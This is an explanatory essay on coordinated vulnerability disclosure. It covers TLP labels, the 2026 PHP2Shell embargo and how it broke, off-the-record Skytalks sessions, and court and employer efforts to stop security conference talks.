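TLP sets no penalties for violations. In an August 2025 talk in FIRST's series, the security analyst Hendrik Adrian pointed out that the standard has no procedure for handling violations, so groups handle them case by case. He proposed a written procedure and recommended a version of TLP from the International Organization for Standardization that includes accountability.

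As with the Chatham House Rule, the main deterrent is probably exclusion. It works if the value of the future warnings a member would lose, multiplied by her chance of getting caught, exceeds what she gains by leaking. In Omar's meeting of twelve, a leak leaves the security chief with eleven suspects, all of whom probably hope for more invitations. If 4,000 organisations have the warning, the chance of catching the leaker is close to zero. A bigger group may have more warnings to offer, which makes membership more valuable, but its members may hold back their most sensitive ones. Fear of exclusion also does little to prevent accidental leaks.

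Exclusion is also a weak threat when the source needs the recipients. Even if the FBI had traced the leak to a state election office, it could hardly have stopped warning those offices in the months before an election. Yahoo News did not belong to any group from which the FBI could expel it.

Coker calls TLP "core to the trust groups we rely on", and Millar cites the number of teams that adopted it before a common standard existed. Both helped to promote TLP. Its wide adoption shows that responders find the labels convenient, but not that the labels prevent leaks. Ducklin advises readers to assume that anything marked GREEN will become public. This seems a sensible rule for speakers too, who would then use a stricter label than GREEN, or give fewer details, when a finding would do serious damage if it appeared in a newspaper.

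Ducklin also reports two objections from people who favour publishing every flaw immediately. They argue that if one insider leaks, or gives the secret away by how she reacts, attackers can work out the rest while everyone outside the group remains unwarned. They also ask who decides which organisations get into the group. The first objection is stronger the longer outsiders have to wait.

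## How embargoes delay publication, and why they break

An embargo is an agreed delay in publication, which a TLP label cannot impose. Security teams use embargoes mostly for flaws in software that many organisations distribute. If one distributor releases its fix on Monday and the others need until Friday, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, then spend four days attacking the other distributors' customers.

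The most complete recent example is PHP2Shell, a nickname for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. The worse flaw let an outsider run commands on some web servers without logging in. A growing group kept it secret for ten weeks, from August to October 2026, but the embargo broke two days before the agreed publication date.

### From a private report to a shared release date

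The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 and privately reported the worse flaw on 11 August, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The Foundation is a nonprofit that pays several of PHP's core developers. In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), it advises people who run smaller projects to answer a report quickly, even if they have nothing substantial to say yet, and to promise only a timeframe they can keep. It also suggests moving the conversation from email to GitHub's private reporting tool, which keeps the discussion and the patch together. The tool has no field for an embargo date, so maintainers have to agree on a timeline with the researcher themselves.

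Next, the maintainers check that the flaw is real. Calif made this easy by bringing a small working exploit. Everyone on PHP's security team accepted the report after seeing the exploit, according to an interview with Volker Dusch, who worked with the team on the fixes (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Many reports fail at this stage. Between 1 July and 21 October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

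Writing the fix took most of the time. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the team opened its advisory, the notice that tells users which versions are affected and what to do, on 27 August. The team had a first version of the fix on 25 September and a final one on 18 October. The fix changed 390 files because the flaw came from an assumption that code all over PHP relied on.

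In the meantime, more organizations have to be told about the flaw. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a packaged version from a distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, or a ready-made image built on one. These distributors need the patch early so that their users can have it on release day. The PHP team also helped adapt the fix for old versions that it no longer supports. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz, which had both reported ways to exploit the flaw, contacted large cloud hosts that the team did not know how to reach. Companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic before it reaches a website, got enough information to write blocking rules in advance. By the end, close to 100 vendors were working to the same release date.

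That date was Thursday 22 October, at 11 a.m. US Eastern time. Under the plan, PHP would publish the new versions and the advisory, the distributors would immediately release their packages, and administrators everywhere could start updating within the hour. It would have been morning in America and afternoon in Europe, so most of the people who had to install the fix would have been awake.

A researcher's conference talk normally comes after the fix is released, but the conference can't move its date if the fix is late. If the talk is on 6 August and the vendor now wants until September, the speaker can withdraw, give the talk without the dangerous details, or go ahead as planned. Some vendors have gone to court to stop a talk. It is better to agree in the first week, while everyone is still on good terms, on what will happen if the fix is late.

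### Deadlines, and the exception for attacks

Without a deadline, maintainers can put off a difficult fix indefinitely. PHP's developers had noticed the first signs of the worse flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. They suspected the flaw might be exploitable but found no concrete way to exploit it. Every fix they considered had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation now calls this delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions.

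After Calif's report, the flaw became the top priority for everyone the Foundation pays to work on security. The working exploit probably contributed more to this than any deadline would have. But a deadline from an outside researcher might well have forced the team to pick one of its imperfect fixes in 2024, when far fewer people were looking for the flaw and AI systems couldn't yet find it easily.

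Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known deadline. It has long given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it is prepared to publish even if the fix is not ready. A vendor that expects repeated extensions has little reason to hurry, so a deadline works only if the researcher will sometimes publish when it passes.

Embargoes usually have an exception for active attacks. Once attackers are using a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps information from defenders, and anyone with a fix or a workaround has good reason to release it early. The definition of an active attack is much less clear. It could include scanning the internet for vulnerable servers, trying an exploit that doesn't work, or breaking into a hospital. The participants may also disagree about who decides that the exception applies. Both problems came up in October.

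### A rough model of how long a secret lasts

A simple model combines the size of the group, the length of the embargo and the chance of rediscovery. Its inputs are invented for illustration.

Suppose *n* parties know the secret, each has a chance *p* of leaking it on any given day, and an outsider has a chance *r* of rediscovering the flaw that day. The chance that the secret holds for one day is (1 − *p*)ⁿ(1 − *r*). The chance that it holds for *t* days is that number raised to the power *t*, which is close to exp(−(*np* + *r*)*t*) when *p* and *r* are small. Here *np* + *r* is the total daily risk, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of days.

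With *p* at 1 in 10,000, each party has less than a 1% chance of leaking over 90 days, which seems quite respectable. The results for a whole group are worse:

| Parties | Daily chance of rediscovery | Length of embargo | Chance the secret lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90 days | 91% |
| 100 | 0 | 90 days | 41% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 days | 17% |
| 10 | 1% | 90 days | 37% |
| 100 | 1% | 14 days | 76% |

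If others are likely to rediscover a finding, shortening the embargo from 90 days to 14 helps much more than cutting the group that knows about it from 100 members to 10. Even if nobody in the group leaked the finding, the embargo would have only a 41% chance of lasting 90 days at that rate of rediscovery.

Telling some parties later also makes an embargo more likely to hold. Ignoring rediscovery, an embargo has an 81% chance of lasting 90 days if ten parties know from the start and the other ninety join for the last 14 days, compared with 41% if all hundred know from the start. Coordinators can therefore include many distributors with a modest increase in risk, as long as the distributors need only a couple of weeks to prepare.

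The model also gives a rough guide to how many parties to tell. Each extra party that joins for 14 days adds about 0.14 percentage points to the risk of a leak. If a leak does each user about as much harm as having no fix ready on release day, a distributor that supplies 1% of users is well worth telling, and one that supplies 0.01% is not. That assumption is debatable, but any decision about whom to tell has to rest on some comparison of this kind.

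A rediscovery rate of 1% a day comes to about 97% over a year, far above the older estimates. Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% a year is equivalent to about 0.016% a day, and the 20% at the top of Herr and Schneier's range for browsers is equivalent to about 0.06% a day. For a group of 100, rediscovery at either of these rates lowers the 41% by no more than three percentage points. Finifter and colleagues' 2.25% for Chrome can't be converted to a daily rate because it doesn't cover a fixed period.

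PHP2Shell looks more like the 1% case, or worse. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying weakness on the same day as Calif. Wiz submitted further ways to exploit it on 24 August, and a fourth company found it in October. One famous flaw in a heavily audited program is weak evidence about the average flaw, but embargoes with a hundred participants tend to be for this sort of program.

The model has several important flaws. It treats every rediscovery as the end of the secret, but OpenAI and Wiz reported what they had found and joined the embargo, so only finders who attack or publish should count towards *r*. It also gives every party the same chance of leaking, though a researcher with a working exploit and a video of it has far more to leak than a packager with a patch file. Finally, it assumes that leaks are independent and that the daily risk stays constant, neither of which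 was true in October.

### How PHP2Shell came out

On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the flaw independently that night. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says it used its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic prompt asking for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. On Saturday, Chainguard received the full details, confirmed that some of its findings matched, and began helping to test the fixes. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out Lorenc's account and the replies to it.

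Lorenc says news started to leak on Monday. The Foundation says the trouble started at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, when the two flaws' numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, began to circulate online. Daubois says the embargo broke in several places that day. An anonymous post on the discussion site Hacker News cited a reliable source, and screenshots of it spread before somebody took it down. A screenshot of an exploit tool credited to Calif and a short video of an attack also got out. Then the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and posted both CVE numbers, while complaining that everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday.

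Calif had published the video by mistake. According to a Foundation statement quoted in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it, and they "accelerated development" of exploits. Calif had been the first to report the flaw and had kept quiet about it for ten weeks, but it was also responsible for one of the more damaging slips. Each disclosure that day also made the next one easier to justify, because a company that would never have been the first to mention the flaw may see little harm in confirming what thousands of people have already read.

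Defenders learned from the rumours how serious the problem was, but got poor advice on what to do about it. Daubois found that the most common recommendation, switching off a particular setting, protected against the less serious flaw but not the worse one. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the workaround listed first in PHP's own advisory, and some listed affected versions that had never existed. An administrator who followed the popular advice on Tuesday night might have believed the server was safe, while the people who knew the advice was inadequate were still under embargo.

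Because an embargo can break early, maintainers have good reason to write a second, shorter advisory at the start, to publish if that happens. It would say which products are affected and how to protect them until the fix arrives. It would have to leave out anything that points to the flaw itself, and sometimes no workaround can be described without revealing the flaw. When one can, it is much better for the maintainers to publish it than to leave worried outsiders guessing.

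The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October. It argued that it could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it. Hundreds of websites went offline that day as companies and governments waited for a patch or installed one.

At 07:41 UTC, more than six hours before the new time, Chainguard published images that contained the fix.

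### Whether the early builds were justified

The Foundation was furious because anyone could now take Chainguard's images apart, find the change and work backwards to the flaw, while nearly all other PHP users were still waiting for updates. It accused Chainguard of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties".

Lorenc praised the maintainers and apologised for the extra stress, but defended the decision. Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort, and a great deal about the coming fixes was already public. Lorenc also says that by Tuesday night several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in use, which under the usual guidelines permits an early release. Chainguard made the builds available to everyone, including non-customers, and Lorenc says the group heard about it immediately.

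Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member who wrote its statement, replied that there had been no confirmed exploits. Adermann said the vendors had reported people probing servers and trying to exploit them, without success. Adermann also said that the team had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as news came in, and that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc and Adermann could both be right about this last point if Chainguard told other researchers and vendors but not the maintainers. Neither has said exactly who was told what, or when.

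Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo would last, because someone is always probing. That is a fair objection, but requiring a confirmed break-in is also a problem, because attackers who succeed don't usually announce it and the group has to wait for a victim to notice.

Evidence that came out later helps each side a little. Amazon reported on 22 October that it had seen attempts to exploit the flaws as early as 17 October, three days before the leak. Somebody outside the group may have found the flaws independently, a member may have leaked them, or a participant may have been testing. Whatever the explanation, the secret was probably less secure than most members of the group believed. However, these too were only attempts. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) reports that dozens of experts said on 23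 October that they knew of none that had succeeded. The security company Sophos had announced a successful attack and then retracted the claim.

Lorenc's better argument is about effort and does not depend on the disputed reports. If one company can find the flaw in an evening with a basic prompt, it would be rash to assume that no attacker has done the same. This supports moving everyone's date forward, which the PHP team had already done. Chainguard still had to decide whether to release six hours before the rest. Doing so helped people who installed its images overnight, but it would have put users of every other distributor at risk if an attacker had reverse-engineered the patch before 14:00.

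Neither the benefit nor the harm seems to have been large. The Foundation's security team had identified no working exploit by the time of the official release. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which tracks attacks on a network of decoy machines, dates the first related activity to 08:36 UTC on 21 October, 55 minutes after Chainguard's images appeared. The scanner could easily have started without the images, because it identified itself by the nickname and one of the catalogue numbers, both of which had been public since the day before.

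On balance the early release looks like a mistake, though a less reckless one than the Foundation's statement suggests. The arrangement also made such a mistake likely. Close to 100 vendors had agreed on a date, and at least one believed it could decide when the exception for attacks applied. A group can settle this beforehand by naming one person who may end the embargo, specifying what evidence that person needs, and giving everyone a single channel for reporting it. Participants could still publish early, but they couldn't as easily claim to be following the rules.

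Punishing Chainguard would be difficult. The PHP team could leave it out of the next embargo, but that would hurt its users, who would get the next fix late. Chainguard might also find the next flaw itself, as it did this one, and then it would have no obligation to keep the flaw secret.

### What the attackers managed afterwards

When an embargo ends, administrators have to patch their systems before attackers exploit the flaw. On 22 October, a day after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, and even a well-kept embargo would not protect those systems.

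Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. Attackers mostly failed, and many of the exploits in circulation were useless outside a laboratory. Dusch tested several that people had shown off on social media and found that they worked only on a specially modified installation. A standard protection, which shuffles where programs keep things in memory, defeated many of the rest. The security company VulnCheck had developed a way past that protection by 23 October, but knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do the same. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noted that attackers were meanwhile scanning for vulnerable servers, so anyone who did get a working exploit would have a list of targets ready.

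The first confirmed successful attacks came within a week. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported attacks that had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers. On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. By 28 October GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts on its decoys and two successes, both from the same address. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported the same day that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

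So defenders seem to have had five to seven days after the release before attacks worked with any regularity, and possibly less if some victims have yet to notice. It is hard to say how much the embargo contributed to this delay, because the flaw was difficult to exploit on real systems and that would have slowed attackers anyway. But the blocking rules and ready-made packages did exist because of the embargo, since the companies that prepared them needed to know about the flaw in advance.

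### How AI weakens embargoes

An embargo is useful only if outsiders would need a long time to find the flaw. AI has shortened that time, and hints shorten it further. In August 2026, the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that a rumour of a flaw was enough for AI agents to track it down. The same may have happened in October, when Chainguard heard that a PHP flaw was about to be disclosed and found it that night. CERT/CC's advice not to tease a flaw was once a precaution against skilled people with time to spare, but anyone who can pay for a few hours of a good model can now follow up a hint.

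In the model above, *r* is therefore low until somebody talks, and then it jumps. If a rumour raises the daily chance of rediscovery to 25% (another invented figure), a group of 100 has only about a 30% chance of keeping the secret for four more days. A vague leak is then almost as bad as a detailed one, so a group that learns of a rumour should probably start planning to release early rather than hope that nobody follows it up.

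Dusch told Barnes that AI also lets anyone turn a patch, or even a finished program that contains it, into an exploit much faster than before. Faster rediscovery is a reason to keep embargoes short, but faster reverse engineering is a reason to make sure everyone releases at the same moment. Preparing for that takes time and means telling more people about the vulnerability.

The volume of disclosures also makes embargoes harder to keep. Lorenc says Chainguard has been working through hundreds a day for three months. PHP's security team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. The team could put other work aside for PHP2Shell because the Foundation pays people full time. A project with one volunteer maintainer and five simultaneous embargoes is likely to miss some of its dates.

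Some of the largest organisations are already changing their rules. Google Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, have new rules for bugs found with AI, according to reports of 1 December 2026. Shorter embargoes are more likely to hold. If 100 parties know about a bug and the daily chance of rediscovery is 1%, the chance of keeping it secret until the deadline rises from 17% over 90 days to 30% over 60 and 55% over 30.

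Red Hat has defended coordination, understandably, because a distributor's customers are left exposed when a fix appears before it has a package ready. PHP2Shell also shows the harm a very short deadline might do. Calif reported the flaw on 11 August. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, two weeks before the PHP team had a first version of the fix, and a 60-day deadline would have expired on 10 October, eight days before the final version. The team had made the flaw its top priority and ended up working weekends and through the night, so a tighter deadline would probably not have produced a good fix much sooner. It might have led to a worse fix, or to publication with no fix at all.

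For most flaws the repair is much smaller, and 30 days may be plenty. The hard cases are those like PHP2Shell, where the flaw is deep in a very widely used program. They take the longest to fix, require telling the most people before publication, and attract the most people with AI tools. Fixed deadlines and long embargoes both work badly for them. Perhaps the most promising approach is to keep the group very small while the developers write the fix, bring in the distributors for the last week or two, and have the emergency advisory ready throughout.

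Conference organisers like to publish a programme weeks ahead, with a title and summary for each talk. A summary that names the product and the kind of flaw is now a usable hint for anyone trying to find the flaw. The speaker can ask for a neutral title until the fix is out. She will probably lose some of her audience, although people at big conferences tend to notice when a well-known researcher is listed with no subject, and to wonder what it is.

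## Off-the-record sessions and stopped talks at Black Hat and DEF CON

A neutral title can keep a flaw out of the conference programme, but the speaker eventually has to describe it in the talk. At Black Hat and DEF CON this usually amounts to publication, because both conferences later put slides and recordings of most talks online. Speakers who want to avoid this can look for a session that bans recording. Manufacturers and employers can also try to stop a talk, and several have, with very mixed results.

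### How a talk reaches the stage

Both conferences choose talks from written proposals, which researchers submit months before the August events. Reviewers want evidence that a finding is real and new, so a proposal about an unrepaired flaw may have to include many of the details the speaker is keeping secret. Under the embargo model, reviewers are additional parties who join the embargo early and stay in it for a long time. A speaker can reduce the risk of a leak by submitting only an outline and withholding technical details until the fix is released, but a vague proposal is easier to reject.

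Reviewers can ask whether the manufacturer knows about the flaw, but they can't easily check the answer, since contacting the manufacturer might reveal the finding. The speaker therefore has to notify the manufacturer. Even after a talk is accepted, an employment contract, a client's non-disclosure agreement or a software licence may legally prevent the speaker from giving it, and the reviewers will probably never see any of these documents.

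Some manufacturers and employers object to a talk only after they see it in the public programme. By then the speaker has booked a flight and journalists have started asking questions.

### Skytalks

Skytalks, a series of unrecorded talks, used to be a track at DEF CON and now runs at BSides Las Vegas, a smaller conference held the same week. According to *SkyTalks*, an undated notice from its time at DEF CON, the ban on cameras and recording protects presenters, some of whom have reason to speak off the record. The organisers also thought the ban made sessions more intimate and that the audience would talk back.

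BSides Las Vegas' *Skytalks* (2026) gives the current rules for the series. To get in, a person needs a conference badge, a face mask and a token for that talk. Everyone must put all electronic devices in airplane mode and put them away. The series welcomes cutting-edge material, criticism of vendors and talks that challenge the industry's norms.

The tokens exist because there are few seats and little space for a queue. In August 2026 there were 15 numbered tokens for three days of talks, and staff handed them out in batches, first come, first served. Each person could take one at a time and had to rejoin the queue for another. The batch at 12:30 on Monday covered four tokens, so someone who wanted all four had to queue four times, and the tokens could run out before they finished.

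The token system at Skytalks limits how many people hear a talk but does little to limit who they are. Anyone with a badge can queue for a token, including a manufacturer's lawyer or a criminal. A closed session, such as Black Hat's summit for heads of corporate security, admits only people whom the organisers have invited or vetted. If something leaks from a closed session, the organisers can start with the guest list, whereas tokens don't identify who attended.

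Skytalks excludes only journalists. BSides Las Vegas' *Code of Conduct & Photo Policy* (2026) bars the press from any off-the-record track but does not define "press". In *Press/Photos/Video restrictions*, an old DEF CON forum thread about cameras, kallahar complained that it had become hard to tell the press from an attendee with a YouTube channel. A blogger with an ordinary badge might therefore attend Skytalks in good faith and write about it afterward.

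It is unclear whether the blogger may do so, because the organisers describe the series as both "off the record" and under "Chatham house rules", and only the second would allow it. Speakers would be wise to assume that anyone in the room can repeat the substance of their talks.

BSides Las Vegas says its staff can enforce the recording ban by making someone delete a recording and prove it, putting the device in secure storage, ejecting the person without a refund or banning them from future events. They don't have to give a warning first. Someone who would rather keep the device can leave with it, but must store it outside the event and get approval before returning. This version of the policy dates from 20 August, two weeks after the 2026 event, so the rules during the talks may have differed slightly.

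Even so, enforcement depends mostly on what staff can see. A phone held up to photograph a slide is obvious, but a phone in a pocket can record sound unnoticed. Airplane mode stops a live broadcast but doesn't prevent recording. Deleting a recording is also less effective than it used to be. One contributor to the thread that kallahar started recalled taking a camera from someone by force and removing the film, which destroyed the only copy, but a phone can upload a picture as soon as its owner turns the connection back on.

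DEF CON itself had loosened its camera rules by the time of that thread, and regulars guessed it had given up because everyone now carried a camera. Of the 40 people who voted in the thread's poll, 27 wanted stricter rules for the press and a ban on constant or secret recording. The voters had chosen to take part in a thread about privacy, so the poll is weak evidence of what most attendees wanted. But it shows why an unrecorded track appeals to some hackers even when the subject is harmless.

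Nobody seems to have published figures on how often people break Skytalks' rules. An anonymous account of a talk would be hard to recognise as a breach, since listeners may be allowed to write one.

The recording ban limits how much detail listeners take away. A listener may remember that a brand of door lock has a weak radio signal, but probably won't remember forty lines of code from a slide shown for ten seconds. The ban also protects speakers who want to criticise a former client or admit a mistake, because a manufacturer that wants to sue has to rely on witnesses instead of a video.

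An off-the-record session is much less suitable for a flaw that hasn't been fixed. Chainguard went looking for the PHP flaw after hearing a hint, and a Skytalks audience would hear far more than that. The speaker should wait for the fix, even if nobody is recording.

### Cisco and the missing pages

The best-known attempt to stop a Black Hat talk took place in July 2005. Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS), had found that an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Many specialists had assumed that an attacker could do no worse to a router than crash it. Cisco had already fixed the flaw Lynn used, but he thought customers did not understand how serious such flaws were and would not hurry to update.

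ISS had supported the talk but agreed with Cisco shortly before the conference to withdraw it. Workers cut Lynn's slides out of the printed proceedings, and ISS told him to speak about something else. On 27 July he resigned and gave the original talk anyway. Cisco and ISS sued him and Black Hat the same day. The parties settled a day later, and Lynn accepted a court order that barred him from discussing the material again.

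Cisco's objections had some basis. It argued that Lynn had obtained the information by reverse-engineering its software in breach of the licence, and that the research was not ready for publication. Many routers were also still running old software, because updating a router means restarting it, which may cut off everyone who depends on it.

However, the effort to keep the finding quiet drew attention to it. Every attendee received a book with pages missing, so they knew which talk to attend. Copies of the slides soon appeared online, and hackers at DEF CON that weekend tried to reproduce the attack, some because the lawsuit had annoyed them. On 29 July, Cisco published a security notice about the flaw, giving its customers much the same warning Lynn had wanted them to have.

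### A court order against three students

Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, obtained a court order before a talk it objected to but still failed to keep the material secret. Three MIT students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, planned to speak at DEF CON on 10 August 2008 about weaknesses in the authority's tickets. Their summary in the programme began, "Want free subway rides for life?" CERT/CC's advice not to tease a flaw is mainly about attackers, but a teasing summary can also alarm the organisation that has to fix it.

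The students met the MBTA a few days before the conference and said they would leave out details needed to copy the attack. The MBTA said the students had not told it enough to judge the risk. It sued on 8 August. The next day a judge ordered the students not to give out information that would help anyone ride free, and they cancelled the talk.

By then DEF CON had given attendees a disc with the slides on it. The MBTA's lawyers then filed a confidential report that the students had written for the agency, to show the judge how serious the problem was. The report became part of the public court record, and it included details that the students had meant to leave out of their talk.

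On 19 August a different judge refused to extend the order. The MBTA had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The judge thought the relevant part of the law probably covered sending harmful code to a computer, but not explaining a weakness to an audience. The MBTA later dropped the case, and the students agreed to help it improve its security.

The MBTA reasonably complained that it had too little time. It couldn't replace a city's ticketing system in the few days between meeting the students and the talk, and riders and taxpayers would have paid for any fraud in the meantime. If the students had approached it in the spring, the two sides might well have agreed on what to leave out. Before filing the report, a lawyer could also have asked the court to seal it (keep it out of the public record).

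### Withdrawals without a court

An employer can often stop a talk more easily than a court can, because it only has to tell an employee not to give it. Lynn was unusual in resigning so that he could give his talk.

Barnaby Jack, a researcher at the network company Juniper, planned to show an attack on cash machines at Black Hat in 2009. A manufacturer asked for more time, and Juniper withdrew the talk about a month before the conference. Jack gave it in July 2010, after moving to another firm, and made two machines on stage pay out cash. By then at least one manufacturer had released a fix. The extra year was useful because such a fix has to be installed on every machine, including those that small operators own in bars and petrol stations.

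Jack had also used the year to look for more attacks, so the audience in 2010 saw a better talk than it would have seen in 2009. The postponement went about as well as one can. The manufacturers' customers got time to update, Jack got to give his demonstration, and nobody needed an injunction. There was still a risk, since anyone else who found the flaws that year could have used them on machines whose owners had no warning.

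In July 2014, Black Hat removed a talk from its programme after Carnegie Mellon University's lawyers told the conference that nobody had approved the material for public release. Two researchers at the university, Alexander Volynkin and Michael McCord, were due to explain how to identify users of Tor, a network that hides where its users are connecting from.

On 30 July the Tor Project, which develops the network's software, announced that someone had been running machines inside the network to identify users. The machines had joined in January, and the project removed them on 4 July. It thought they probably belonged to the researchers, from whom it had spent months trying to get information. The hints it eventually received led it to look for the attack, and it then published a fix.

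Tor's developers protected users even though the talk never took place. They might have acted much sooner if the researchers had reported the weakness to them. A judge's order in a criminal case later confirmed that the university's institute had identified a defendant's internet address during research on Tor, and that the FBI had obtained it with a subpoena. This compelled disclosure affected people who used Tor to avoid being identified. Some of them were criminals, but Tor also has users with ordinary or urgent reasons for privacy, such as journalists' sources.

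The two researchers worked at the institute that houses CERT/CC, whose advice on coordinated disclosure many people in security follow. That doesn't make the advice any worse, but even an organisation that teaches others to report flaws to the people who can fix them may face pressure not to do so from a funder, its legal department or the police.

### An order to delete published research

In July 2026 a US court ordered researchers to take down work that had been public for weeks. The legal argument could apply equally to a speaker's slides or code, although the work did not come from a conference talk.

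On 18 June the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology published an article and code about a flaw in chips that Apple introduced in 2018 and 2019. Someone with physical possession of an affected phone can use the flaw to control how it starts up. According to MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026), the chips are in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11 series, among other devices. A software update cannot fix the flaw because the faulty code is permanently embedded in the chip.

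Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that sells phone-hacking tools to police and other government customers, sued on 7 July, alleging that the research came from its own secret project. According to the complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026), an engineer named Mario Del Gaudio worked on the project for Magnet between November 2023 and November 2024 and later became affiliated with Paradigm Shift. Magnet also says that Paradigm Shift ignored several demands to remove the material.

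*Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, describes the ruling. At a hearing on 16 July, Judge Victoria Marie Calvert made a preliminary finding that Magnet was likely to succeed on its trade secret and breach of contract claims, without deciding who was right. She ordered Paradigm Shift and Del Gaudio to take down the article, code and technical write-up by 11:59 p.m. on 23 July, and MacRumors reported the next day that the blog post was gone. Paradigm Shift maintains that its research was independent.

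Cisco and the MBTA could both say they needed time to fix something. Magnet, by contrast, had been using the flaw to get into phones and did not want Apple to fix it. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports Magnet's argument that publication had alerted Apple and allowed a possible fix, which made the flaw less valuable to Magnet's customers. Magnet says its tools let police recover evidence that would otherwise be inaccessible. Paradigm Shift was not neutral either, since it also develops such tools for governments.

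Magnet's argument about Apple is open to doubt. Paradigm Shift said when it published the work that it had coordinated the disclosure with Apple. If so, Apple already knew about the flaw. Apple also can't repair the chips in existing phones, though it might find ways to make the flaw less useful. The more obvious damage to Magnet was that its competitors could now get something similar for free. By 15 July, Elcomsoft, which also sells phone forensics software, had already published its own modified version of the code and was working on adding the attack to its products (*A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches*, 2026).

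The deadline for deletion came eight days after Elcomsoft's post and 35 days after the original article. Court orders of this kind generally bind the people named in the lawsuit and those acting with them, not everyone who has downloaded a copy. Deletion therefore offered phone owners little protection and removed the fullest explanation of the risk. It may still have been worthwhile for Magnet, because it discouraged Paradigm Shift from publishing improvements and strengthened Magnet's bargaining position in its claim for money.

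If the allegations are true, Magnet has an ordinary grievance. Companies could hardly let contractors work on confidential projects if the contractors were free to publish the results after moving to a competitor. But an honest researcher's conduct may look much the same to an outsider. Someone who spends a year studying a chip for one employer will know where to look when she studies it for the next, and may not be able to say which ideas she brought with her.

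*Policy Pulse* points out that the usual legal protections for researchers don't cover claims that somebody stole a trade secret or broke a contract. A company may promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith, and the US Justice Department has a policy against charging them, but these protections deal with anti-hacking laws. The gap isn't new. Cisco and ISS also relied on trade secrets and contracts in 2005, while the MBTA relied mainly on an anti-hacking law and lost.

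A speaker who used to work for a competitor should therefore get legal advice before submitting a proposal, and keep dated notes of how she found the flaw. The manufacturer's agreement to a publication date does not protect her from a lawsuit, since Magnet could have sued even if Apple had approved the whole article.

### Does suppression spread a finding?

Hackers often say that trying to suppress a finding only makes it famous. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph of her house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. In the month after the news came out, more than 420,000 people visited the website hosting it.

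None of the conference cases allows such a clear comparison of before and after. Lynn's talk would have attracted attention without a lawsuit, because Cisco's routers were widely used and he was showing something many specialists had thought impossible. The students' talk would have attracted attention too, because it promised free travel. The lawsuits almost certainly brought both findings to people who don't follow security conferences, but nobody can say how many of them would have heard anyway.

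The kind of information that spreads also matters. The lawsuit in the iPhone case produced a second round of headlines, such as *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026). Most readers of such stories learn only that the flaw exists, which is harmless when it has been public for a month. Specialists who could use the code had probably seen it in June. But the lawsuit in the Boston case put new technical details into the public record, which could have helped someone copy the attack.

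In each case where suppression backfired, the material had also left the researcher's control before the lawyers arrived. Lynn had an audience waiting and was prepared to lose his job, DEF CON had distributed the students' slides, and Paradigm Shift's code had been online for nearly three weeks when Magnet sued. Juniper withdrew Jack's talk before he had given away the details, and he accepted the decision, so they stayed secret enough for a manufacturer to prepare a fix. The Tor researchers' full talk never came out either, although its title and summary had been public.

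Conferences can make suppression easier or harder by choosing when to release slides. If organisers hold them until the speaker has finished, a last-minute agreement to postpone the talk can still keep the findings private. Holding the slides also gives a manufacturer more time to go to court, so a researcher who expects a lawsuit may want to publish everything early. Speakers should find out which practice the conference follows before sending their slides.

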